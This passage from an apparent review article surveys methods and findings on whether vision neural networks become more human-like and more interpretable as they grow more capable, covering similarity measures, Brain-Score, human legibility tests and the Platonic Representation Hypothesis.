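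$$P(k) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

If $S$ is 3 for a dog and a wolf, and 1 for either of them with a car, the formula predicts that people will pick the car about 79% of the time. A computer then searches for the numbers $x$ that make the recorded choices most probable, with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. *VICE* (2022) writes the search as

$$\min_{x \ge 0} \; -\log P(\text{choices} \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{i,d} x_{id}$$

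where $x_{id}$ is the value of object $i$ on dimension $d$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. No value may be negative, so one property cannot cancel another, which makes the dimensions easier to interpret. Researchers then look at the objects with the highest values on each dimension and give it a name, such as "food" or "round".

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues used a variant of this method to obtain 68 dimensions from people's choices. They treated the image classifier VGG-16 as another participant and obtained 70 dimensions from its choices. These totals are not counts of concepts, because a smaller set of dimensions can predict people's choices almost as well. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*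 (2026) reports that 35 dimensions predict 63.97% of people's choices correctly, compared with 64.12% for an earlier set of 66.

### Comparing whole patterns of similarity

VGG-16 represents a picture with 4,096 numbers in the layer that Mahner and colleagues used, while their description of human judgement has 68, so the two lists can't be compared directly. Researchers can instead build a similarity matrix for each system, a table with a row and a column for every picture, where each cell records how alike two pictures are for that system. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, correlates the cells of the two tables. The correlation between people and VGG-16 was 0.55, a moderate match, but this figure doesn't show which properties agree.

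Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a close relative that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks. Let $X$ hold one network's activations, with a row for each picture and a column for each unit, after subtracting each unit's average. Let $Y$ be the same for another network. The similarity matrices are $K = XX^{\mathsf T}$ and $L = YY^{\mathsf T}$, and

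$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

CKA is 1 when the matrices are the same up to overall scale. It does not change when the space of activations is rotated, for instance by mixing two units in a way that preserves all distances. So a network with a single "dog" neuron and a network that spreads "dog" over a hundred neurons can have a CKA of 1, although someone reading neurons one at a time would find the single neuron far easier to interpret. Properties that cause large differences in activity count for most of the score. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) lists a related criticism of similarity scores in general, that simple features can outweigh complex ones.

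Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, preferred a measure that considers only close neighbours. For each of $n$ pictures, it takes the $k$ most similar pictures in system $A$ and in system $B$, and averages the overlap between the two lists:

$$m = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

If a photograph of a beagle has 10 nearest neighbours in each network and the networks share 4 of them, its score is 0.4. Unrelated networks would share about $k/n$ of their $k$ nearest neighbours among $n$ pictures by chance, which is 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,000 pictures.

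The choice of $k$ and $n$ affects what a score means. If $k$ is as large as the collection, any two systems agree perfectly. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a small collection, two systems may agree on a neighbour because the collection contains nothing closer. Among a million pictures, a vision model might match a car with another in the same pose, while a language model working from captions might match it with another of the same make. A score from 1,000 pictures is therefore mainly evidence of how far the systems agree on broad categories.

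Different measures can even rank the same networks in opposite orders. Suppose a person and two networks each place eight pictures along a line, with similar pictures close together:

| | Dog | Wolf | Cat | Lion | Car | Van | Boat | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 21 | 24 | 25 |
| Network A | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20 | 24 | 21 | 25 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 4 | 5 | 24 | 25 |

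Network A keeps animals far from vehicles, as the person does, but gets the closest pairs wrong, for example by putting the dog next to the cat. Network B gets every closest pair right but mixes up the broad groups. Across all 28 pairs of pictures, the correlation with the person's distances is 0.95 for network A and 0.04 for network B. When only each picture's nearest neighbour is compared ($k = 1$), network A scores 0 and network B scores 1. Real comparisons are rarely this extreme, but Huh and colleagues found only a weak trend towards agreement between networks when they used CKA, and a clearer one when they compared nearest neighbours. CKA also varies with the size of the networks, so comparisons across sizes need a correction.

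### Predicting brain activity

Researchers can also test whether a network's activity predicts a brain's. In the Brain-Score benchmark, which *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes, a monkey and a network see the same pictures. One of its tests uses 3,200 pictures and 168 recording sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. On part of the data, researchers fit a linear map from the network's representation $a(x)$ to the response at each site:

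$$\hat{y}(x) = W a(x) + b$$

They then predict the responses to the remaining pictures and correlate these predictions with the recordings. The score is the median correlation across sites. Holding pictures back is essential because a network with more units than pictures can usually fit any set of responses exactly.

A neuron's response to the same picture varies between showings, so this test needs a noise ceiling too. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) explains that without one, a low score could be due to a poor model or unreliable recordings.

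The fitted map is a bigger problem. It can amplify a pattern that hardly matters in the network and give no weight to everything else, so a network full of concepts that monkeys lack might still score well. Avitan and Golan measured how misleading such maps can be, using the odd-one-out choices instead of brain data. They fitted 20 vision models to people's choices, had one of them generate artificial choices with a human amount of noise, and refitted all 20 to see whether that same model predicted the artificial choices best, as it should. It did so less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million triplets, and less than half the time with 100,000. Without a fitted map, the models are easier to tell apart but predict human choices much less accurately. Avitan and Golan caution that the size of the problem for brain data is unknown.

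Brain data provide some direct evidence, however. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), researchers changed a single network's weights while keeping the function it computes fixed. Its Brain-Score changed by as much as it would if they had switched to a different design.

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue that the choice of measure matters little when the task is hard enough. They prove that if two networks match up to a linear map at two neighbouring layers, at least some of their individual units must also match. The guaranteed share is the number of units the task forces a layer to use, divided by the number the layer has. If a task needs 100 units in a layer of 1,000, the guaranteed share is only 10%, so the theorem guarantees much less for large networks with spare capacity than for lean ones.

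### Testing single features

Measuring legibility requires a different kind of test, in which people examine one feature at a time. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), participants see nine pictures that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new pictures activates it more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. In a variant from *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), the two new pictures are copies of the same photograph with different parts hidden, so participants have to work out which part activates the unit.

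These tests don't require anyone to describe the feature in words. But Mahner and colleagues also collected descriptions. They showed 12 people pictures from several levels of each VGG-16 dimension's range, and each person gave every dimension up to five labels.

A feature can pass a test with human participants and still differ from the concept people see in it. A participant might succeed just by noticing that all the strong examples are green. Tests that use only extreme examples also don't measure moderate responses. One VGG-16 dimension seemed to match the human "animal" dimension, but it was also high for cages and mesh, and very low for some pictures of animals.

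### Same answers, different concepts

Suppose a person groups pictures by whether they show an animal, and a network groups them by whether they show fur. Both assign 1 to a dog, 1 to a horse and 0 to a bicycle, so their similarity matrices for these pictures are identical and both pick the bicycle as the odd one out. Their choices differ only on a set such as a dog, a lizard and a fur coat, where the person pairs the dog with the lizard and the network pairs it with the coat. Mahner and colleagues found many triplets on which VGG-16 and people made the same choice for different reasons.

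Better test pictures will not always reveal a difference between a network's strategy and a person's. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two programs that sort a list by different steps but always produce the same result. Making the same mistakes is necessary but not sufficient for two systems to share a strategy.

Two systems can also share a representation but use it differently. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows mathematically, for simple networks, that later layers can change what a network does while the representation at an earlier layer stays the same. A network might therefore group dogs exactly as people do but draw different conclusions about them. People expect a dog to be alive, to bark and perhaps to bite. The measures above don't test for these expectations, because they compare only final choices or which inputs produce similar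 activity. Testing for them requires the stricter method that *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes. Researchers could strengthen a language model's representation of "dog" while it describes a quiet garden, and see whether the description now includes barking.

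## Do stronger vision models become more human-like and easier to understand?

Vision is convenient for testing Olah's curve because classifiers have improved steadily since AlexNet and anyone can download hundreds of them. Researchers rank the networks by accuracy on ImageNet, then check whether agreement with people rises up to human level and falls beyond it. The most direct study found that agreement rose and then fell, but the fall began before networks reached human level. Studies using other measures disagree about whether agreement falls at all. Fewer researchers have tested whether stronger networks are easier to understand, and they have found little sign of it.

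### Predicting monkey neurons

About a year after AlexNet appeared, neuroscientists found that networks trained to classify objects also predicted the activity of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys. The more accurate classifiers predicted it better. This raised the hope that engineers would produce better models of the brain just by making classifiers more accurate.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, argue that improving a network's accuracy no longer makes it a better model of biological vision. They began with public results from Brain-Score, a benchmark that fits a linear map from a network's activity to predict the responses of recorded neurons. Predictions improved with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70%, where networks explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Above 70%,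 more accurate networks made worse predictions.

Anyone can submit a network to Brain-Score under a pseudonym, so Linsley, Feng and Serre repeated the comparison with several hundred networks from TIMM, a public library that covers a decade of computer vision. They also used different recordings, which *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail. Two monkeys kept their eyes on a dot while each picture appeared in many positions, so that the neurons responded to one small part of it at a time. Together, the responses form a heatmap of the parts of the picture that the neurons responded to.

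The researchers compared the networks with people on a version of ImageNet that accepts several correct labels when a picture contains several objects. An earlier study had measured five people's performance on it over a year. Of the TIMM networks, 111 (30%) scored within the human range, and four did better than people, all from a family called EVA. EVA-02, released in 2023, predicted the neurons no better than MobileNetV3, a network from 2019. The networks' predictions of the neurons stopped improving and began to get worse at TResNet, a version of ResNet built to run fast on graphics chips.

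### Which parts of a picture matter

A third comparison used human importance maps from an online game called ClickMe, in which players teach a virtual student to recognise objects by highlighting the parts of a picture that identify the object. The researchers computed a similar map for each network from the gradient, which measures how much the network's score for its answer would change if each pixel changed. If people mark a bird's head but the network's score depends mostly on the branch, the two maps correlate poorly.

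Agreement between network and human maps again rose with accuracy, then fell steeply. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched best, and its maps accounted for about half of the variation in the human maps. Networks more accurate than this one relied more on background textures, watermarks and printed labels.

These maps are evidence about where a network finds its information, but only indirect evidence about its concepts. Two systems can both rely on a dog's ears while one uses their shape and the other their colour. The players also marked the regions they believed were important, which may not be the ones their own vision relies on. Still, Linsley and colleagues report that different players marked much the same regions, and that these regions helped people recognise objects more than merely eye-catching regions did.

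### How firm are the turning points?

On Brain-Score, the decline began too early to fit Olah's curve well, because a network with 70% accuracy on ImageNet is still well below the human range. Olah did say that ordinary vision models already had some abstractions that people lack, which could explain some early divergence. But he expected a decline because systems would run out of human concepts to learn, and a network at 70% presumably still has some left.

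The way the researchers drew the trend also makes some decline inevitable. Their lines follow the networks that best match the neurons at each level of accuracy. Such a line can't rise above its peak, because any more accurate network that matched the neurons better would become the new peak. The evidence is therefore the size of the drop, and EVA-02's fall to the level of a much weaker network is more telling than the slope of the line. Even so, only four networks outperformed people, and the best of four will usually match the neurons less well than the best of several hundred, even if there is no real decline.

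Two of the three peaks belong to unusual networks. The Brain-Score peak belongs to a network designed to better predict neurons' responses, so it is a poor guide to what ordinary training produces at that accuracy. The importance-map peak belongs to the ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which makes a network less sensitive to faint pixel patterns. Because the maps are computed from a network's sensitivity to pixels, this training may improve its map more than its concepts.

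The recordings behind the heatmaps are also narrow, covering 95 neurons in two monkeys, with 14 pictures for each animal. The electrodes sat in areas that respond especially to faces, though the neurons also responded to other objects. In 2023, Linsley and colleagues found the same downward trend in three other sets of recordings on Brain-Score, so it is not a quirk of those 28 pictures. But nobody knows whether it would hold for the many parts of the visual system that the electrodes did not reach.

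The biggest problem is that other things changed as accuracy rose. Over the same decade engineers adopted transformers, much larger networks and training pictures scraped from the web, and any of these could have reduced the match to neurons. Linsley and colleagues tried to separate these factors with an analysis of variance, which estimates how much each factor contributes. Among the networks less accurate than TResNet, ImageNet accuracy and the amount of training data both predicted the match. Among the more accurate ones, no design choice did, whether size, depth, type of architecture or diversity of data. The researchers conclude that the methods behind superhuman accuracy have nothing to do with how primates see. That may be right, but nobody has identified what causes the decline, and the result gives no particular support to the idea that capability itself is responsible.

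### Brain scans of people show a rise

A cleaner test would hold the design fixed and change only the network's size or training data. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) came close in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* by concentrating on ConvNeXt, a family of convolutional networks that share a basic design but vary in size. They compared the networks with fMRI scans of people who looked at thousands of photographs. These scans measure blood flow in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels.

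They reduced every network's representation to its 300 most important directions, to compare large and small networks using the same number of values. Then they used a linear map to predict each voxel's activity from these values, as Brain-Score does for neurons. The match improved with ImageNet accuracy, network size and the amount of training data. In some higher visual areas, the typical network reached about 60% of the noise ceiling. The link between ImageNet accuracy and match weakened when Yu and colleagues pooled 51 networks of four designs, but remained statistically significant.

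This contradicts the monkey results over much the same range. A small ConvNeXt already scored 74.3% in the 2023 monkey study, so most of the family lies beyond the supposed turning point at 70%. One possible explanation is that a voxel averages over many neurons, so it may register broad distinctions, such as animals versus vehicles, but miss the finer ones on which strong networks and monkeys differ. Differences in species, brain area and pictures could also matter.

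In Yu and colleagues' ranking of the ConvNeXt networks, the five that best matched the brain area that responds to bodies were all trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories, without the usual final training on the standard 1,000 categories. Otherwise similar networks that had this final training matched the brain less well. The final training is meant to raise the benchmark score and presumably adds little to a network's general ability, so ImageNet accuracy is an imperfect measure of capability. All the TIMM networks in the monkey study had this final training.

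Yu and colleagues also looked for a property of the representations that might explain the rise. Local intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent ways in which a picture's close neighbours differ from it. If $T_j$ is the distance from a picture to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate from $K$ neighbours is

$$\hat m_K = \left[ \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{T_K}{T_j} \right]^{-1}$$

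The dimension is near 2 for points scattered evenly over a flat sheet and near 3 for points that fill a room. Networks with a lower dimension matched the brain better and classified more accurately. Larger networks and those trained on more data tended to have lower dimensions. Perhaps stronger networks discard more of the incidental differences between similar pictures, as people do, but these are only correlations, and the researchers say the reason for the link is unclear.

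### Errors on distorted pictures

Brain data leave open whether stronger networks behave more like people. Xu and colleagues compared the mistakes that people and networks make on pictures with 65 kinds and levels of distortion, such as blur, noise and low contrast. Earlier comparisons had matched these by their technical settings, which reveal little about how hard the pictures are for people. Xu and colleagues used human accuracy to define the scale. They converted each accuracy $p$ to $l = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which spreads out values near 100%, and computed

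$$\Delta = \frac{\bar l_{\text{distorted}} - \bar l_{\text{clear}}}{s_{\text{clear}}}$$

where the bars are averages and $s_{\text{clear}}$ is the spread of people's scores on clear pictures. If people get 95% of clear pictures right and 80% of blurred ones, the converted values are about 2.9 and 1.4. With a spread of 0.5, $\Delta$ is about −3. Quite different distortions can then count as equally hard.

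On moderately hard pictures, convolutional networks and models trained on pictures with text matched people better than vision transformers did, relative to how much people agreed with one another. On very hard pictures, transformers caught up with the models trained with text, and convolutional networks fell far behind. With heavy blur or noise, convolutional networks' errors had almost nothing in common with people's. This fits the networks' reliance on small-scale detail, which heavy blur and noise destroy.

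The vision transformers were typically more accurate than the convolutional networks on clear pictures, but their mistakes on moderately hard ones looked less human. Accuracy on clear pictures is therefore a poor guide to whether a network makes mistakes like people's. Part of this gap in human-likeness may be an artefact of the agreement score. Half of the score is error consistency, which tends to drop when a network is more accurate than the people it is compared with. The other half, how often both give the same wrong label, is less affected by this.

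The models trained with text were the most consistently human-like. They are also among the newer designs with the most training data, which is some evidence that models keep becoming more human-like as they get stronger. But Xu and colleagues compared families of networks that differ in many ways, so they can't separate the effect of scale from that of learning with captions. No model came close to the human ceiling overall. One person's mistakes in reading the pictures predicted another person's mistakes better than they predicted any model's answers.

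### Geometry and relations

Recognising objects is only one part of human vision. In *Computer Vision Models Show Human-Like Sensitivity to Geometric and Topological Concepts*, Wang and Varma (2025) tested eight networks on 43 simple concepts, such as parallel lines, symmetry and rotation. Each question shows six drawings, five of which share the concept, and the task is to find the exception. A network's answer is the drawing whose representation is, on average, least similar to the others. Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. The table shows results for five of the networks and for three groups of people, including the Mundurucu, an indigenous Amazonian group with little or no formal schooling.

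| | Training pictures | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, convolutional | 1.3 million | 40.0 |
| ViT, transformer | 14 million | 46.7 |
| DINOv2, transformer | 142 million | 48.9 |
| CLIP, pictures with text | 400 million | 37.8 |
| ALIGN, pictures with text | 700 million | 24.4 |
| US children aged 3 to 6 | | 37.7 |
| Mundurucu adults and children | | 65.3 |
| US adults | | 85.1 |

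The two transformers also did well or badly on the same kinds of concept as the young children, with correlations above 0.9. These correlations are less impressive than they sound because they are based on only seven groups of concepts, some with just three or four questions. A difference of two percentage points between networks is about one question.

ALIGN had the most training data and the lowest score. Models with CLIP's design come close to people on several tests of object recognition, but CLIP did no better than small children on this test. Captions seldom mention whether two lines are parallel, which may be why models that learn from captions do poorly on it. A single trend line for how closely models match people hides such differences between tests.

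*Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (2025) compares more than 200 networks with macaques, US children and adults, and adults of the Tsimane, an indigenous people of Bolivia, and finds a similar split. Larger networks were sometimes better at reasoning about shapes and relations, but their size could make them less like people in how they grouped objects by meaning. As tasks became more abstract, both the networks' and the monkeys' choices moved further from those of adult humans.

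### Can people understand the stronger networks?

Olah's graph was about how easily people can understand a network, and most of the evidence on this comes from tests in which people examine one unit at a time. Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel ran a large test of this kind for *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They had reason to expect that scale would make units easier to understand, because networks with more training data had made more human-like decisions in earlier work, and larger networks have more room to give each feature its own unit.

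The nine networks tested ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some had been trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. Participants saw examples of images that activated a randomly chosen unit strongly or weakly, then picked which of two new photographs activated it more. They were right about 80% of the time, with little difference between networks. No network was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, from 2014, and the newest designs were slightly harder.

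Neither accuracy nor human-like decisions predicted how well people understood a network's units. Olah assumes that networks with human-like concepts will be readable. The result for human-like decisions is some evidence against this, though not decisive, because a network can make human-like decisions using concepts quite unlike people's.

The 80% also overstates how well people understood the units. In the standard test, the two new photographs are the ones that activate the unit most and least. When the researchers chose slightly less extreme photographs for two of the networks, participants did much worse. When the examples were computer-generated images, their accuracy was close to chance. People could recognise what a unit responds to most strongly, but had little idea how it responds to other images.

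Nine networks are too few to establish a trend. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that judges how similar two pictures look. Let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity between a new picture $q$ and a set of examples $E$. The program subtracts the picture's similarity to the weak examples $E^-$ from its similarity to the strong ones $E^+$:

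$$d(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

It then turns the difference between the two new pictures, $q^+$ and $q^-$, into a probability of choosing correctly:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,(d(q^+) - d(q^-))}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the program's confidence, and a unit's score is its average $p$ over 20 questions. For units that people had already judged, the program's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.80, close to the maximum possible given the noise in the human data.

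The researchers scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks for legibility. Legibility fell as ImageNet accuracy rose, with a correlation of about −0.5, and GoogLeNet scored highest. The most legible units were about equally legible across networks, which differed mainly in how many of their units made no sense at all. The decline could therefore come from stronger networks having more units that respond to a mix of unrelated things, rather than from their having clear concepts that are foreign to humans.

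They also followed a single ResNet-50 through training, which keeps the design and the data fixed. Its score jumped during the first pass through the data, then declined for the rest of training while accuracy kept improving. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which are easy to understand, and later replaces them with more complex ones. The partly trained network was the easiest to understand, which makes it more like the simple models at the left edge of Olah's curve than those in the valley of confused abstractions, where we might have expected it.

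One result from the same study does fit Olah's reasoning. Wider layers tended to be more legible, as one would expect if having more units means that features no longer have to share them. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which also calculates legibility from example pictures, supports the rising part of the curve more directly. By its measures, smaller and weaker convolutional networks are usually harder to interpret than better ones. Transformers also tend to score low, so the improvement does not seem to carry over from one design to another. Because these automated measures conflict, it is hard to say whether legibility rises at all.

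### A flaw in the choice between two pictures

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found that participants can often choose the right picture without knowing what the unit responds to. For example, if all the weak examples show corn and one of the two new pictures also shows corn, participants can work out that the other picture must be the answer.

To measure this effect, Colin and colleagues replaced the strong examples with pictures from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Participants should then have scored about 50%, but they got 60.0% right for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. In the 2023 study, the ResNet had seemed slightly easier to understand, with 83% right against the transformer's 80%. Compared with the new baselines, though, the strong examples raised scores by about 27 points for the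 transformer and 23 for the ResNet.

This weakens the comparisons between networks in the 2023 study, where most of the differences were no larger than this error. It also affects the 835-network ranking, because the program solves the same puzzle and can benefit from the weak examples too. A test with this flaw is poor evidence for or against the idea that legibility improves with scale. The flaw hardly explains the decline within a single network during training, unless the help from the weak examples also changed over that time.

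### Pointing at features and describing them

Colin and colleagues designed two tests that did not include a second picture for participants to rule out. They tested features from a sparse autoencoder rather than single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to split a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each model, they selected features that mattered for its answers on the same 559 photographs, so that participants saw features with similar roles in every model.

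All six models were vision transformers. The small ViT-S and the larger ViT-B had learned from pictures with category labels. The other four were foundation models, which learn from very large datasets and serve as a basis for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from pictures alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learn from pictures with text. The results come from 377 participants who passed checks on their attention and understanding.

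In the pointing test, participants studied nine pictures that strongly activate a feature, with heatmaps of where it is active, and a computer-generated image that activates it even more. They then clicked where they expected to find the feature in a new picture. Let $p$ be the share of the new picture's heatmap that is weaker than the clicked spot, and $p_\mu$ the share that is weaker than the heatmap's average. For clicks above the average, the score is

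$$s = 0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu}$$

and a similar formula covers clicks below it. If 70% of the picture is weaker than average and the participant clicks a spot stronger than 94% of it, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24 / 0.30, or 0.9. An average spot always scores 0.5, so features that light up one small patch and features that spread over half the picture are on the same scale.

In the describing test, participants wrote what they thought the feature was and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A program then measured how well each description fitted the parts of the pictures where the feature was active. Descriptions paired with the wrong feature scored 0.19. Another program measured the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

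| | Pointing (%) | Fit of description | Agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored lower than ViT-B, a model of about the same size, on pointing and on both measures of the descriptions. People were most confident about DINOv2, although they did badly at locating its features and agreed least about what those features were. A researcher who used people's confidence to choose the easiest model to understand would therefore probably have chosen the wrong one.

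Some of these gaps depend on the kind of heatmap used. When Colin and colleagues recalculated the pointing scores with a different kind, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and its lead over CLIP from 6.3 to 1.6. DINOv2 and SigLIP stayed well behind. The labelled models may also have had an advantage unrelated to being weaker. They were trained to sort pictures into categories that people named, and the tests used features from near the end of the network, where this training has the most influence.

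Performance on three tasks did not significantly predict legibility. The correlation with the pointing score was −0.48 for classification and −0.54 for dividing a picture into its objects and regions. Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and legibility are largely independent. Six models are too few to establish that, because a correlation between so few points must be above about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. The results are stronger evidence against a large improvement in legibility with capability than against a moderate decline.

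Two other properties were associated with legibility. The first was how concentrated a feature is within a picture, which had a correlation of 0.91 with the pointing score. A feature that responds only to a wheel is easier to identify than one that responds to a wheel, the road and the general look of a street. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on pointing, so strong models need not have diffuse features.

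The other was agreement with people on broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or a patch of grass. This agreement, measured on the THINGS dataset, had a correlation of 0.84 with the pointing score. Agreement on fine visual detail or on which parts of a picture matter did not predict legibility. These results partly support Olah's assumption that human-like concepts make a network readable, if "human-like" means sorting the world into similar broad groups. They also suggest that human importance maps, from which the strongest networks had diverged so much, are a poor guide to legibility. With only six models, though, the two properties that predicted legibility may simply occur together.

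Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may succeed partly through "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. Such features would fit the right-hand side of Olah's curve, except that Olah expected the concepts at that end to be crisp, and the features Colin and colleagues describe are diffuse and mix objects with their surroundings. A low score doesn't show whether a diffuse feature is a sophisticated concept that people lack or an ordinary mixture that the sparse autoencoder failed to separate.

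These experiments also did not test how much effort a feature takes to learn, which is how Olah described the downward slope. In the 2023 study each participant judged 40 different units, and Colin and colleagues' sessions lasted 10 to 13 minutes. A feature that someone could learn in an afternoon, as Olah did with details of dog breeds, would score as badly as one that nobody could ever learn. Almost all of the six models were also the same size. In the only comparison of sizes, between the two labelled transformers, the larger scored 5.7 points higher on pointing, which fits the rising part of the curve.

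## Do separately trained networks converge on the same concepts?

Olah's explanation of the valley implies that strong networks should end up with the same abstractions, regardless of who built them or what data they learned from. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a bold version of this claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. In 2026, several research groups disputed the evidence for it, and another study examined whether people also have the concepts that networks share.

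### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The Platonic representation hypothesis holds that networks with different designs, tasks, training data and even kinds of input are converging on a single statistical model of reality. It is named after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that real objects cast on a wall. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, so a network that learns to predict either well may have to model that world.

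Huh and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised world. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together or came from a random draw. Their best strategy is to make the similarity of two observations reflect how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

$$f(x_a) \cdot f(x_b) = \log \frac{P(x_a \mid x_b)}{P(x_a)} + c$$

If forks appear in 1% of scenes but in 20% of scenes with a plate, a fork is 20 times as likely when there is a plate, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 3. The ratio is a fact about the world, so a network that sees photographs and a network that reads descriptions would learn the same similarities. The proof requires every scene to have exactly one picture and one description, with no information lost in either. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and it is hard to see how a picture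 could express a belief in free speech.

Something like this seems to happen with colour. Huh and colleagues estimated the similarities between colours from how often they occur together in photographs, and separately from language models trained only on text. Both roughly reproduced the arrangement of colours that people perceive.

For their main evidence, Huh and colleagues compared models using the near-neighbour score, the share of each picture's nearest neighbours that two models have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more alike than the weaker ones. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16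 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. A network that has to solve many tasks has fewer representations to choose from, because each must suit all the tasks. A larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation, which is close to Olah's explanation of the valley. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, and if this tendency grows with size, it would keep large networks from using their spare capacity to develop their own complicated representations.

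### How width and depth inflate the scores

Stronger networks tend to have more layers and more numbers in each representation. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that both can raise similarity scores even when two networks have nothing in common.

Width matters most for measures such as CKA, which compare two whole tables of similarities. If a network describes each of 1,024 pictures with several thousand numbers, every picture can be about equally unlike all the others and similar only to itself. Two networks of this kind have nearly the same table, even if they disagree completely about which pictures go together. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average score that two networks get when someone randomly shuffles which picture goes with which caption:

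$$\mathbb{E}[\text{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{D_A D_B}}{n-1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pictures, and $D_A$ and $D_B$ are roughly how many independent directions each network uses. With 1,024 pictures, two networks would score about 0.05 by chance if each used 50 directions, and about 0.49 if each used 500. The near-neighbour score expected by chance is about 0.01 for 10 neighbours, however wide the networks are.

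Deeper networks have many more chances to get a high similarity score by luck. Researchers do not know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, while two with 40 layers each give 1,600.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring how high the score goes when there is nothing to find:

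1. Compute the score as usual, including the search for the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle the captions at random, so that pictures no longer go with their own captions, and repeat the whole search.
3. Do this many times, for example 200, and find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Rescale the original score $s$ so that anything at or below the threshold counts as zero and a perfect match still counts as 1:

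$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

The correction can change which pair of networks looks more alike. A score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14, while a score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45 becomes 0.09.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Before the correction, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and they found no systematic increase with scale. The near-neighbour score's correlation stayed at about 0.85. More capable language models therefore agreed more with the vision models on which pictures are neighbours, but not on how far apart the pictures are. They propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on local relations between things.

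### Broad agreement between pictures and text

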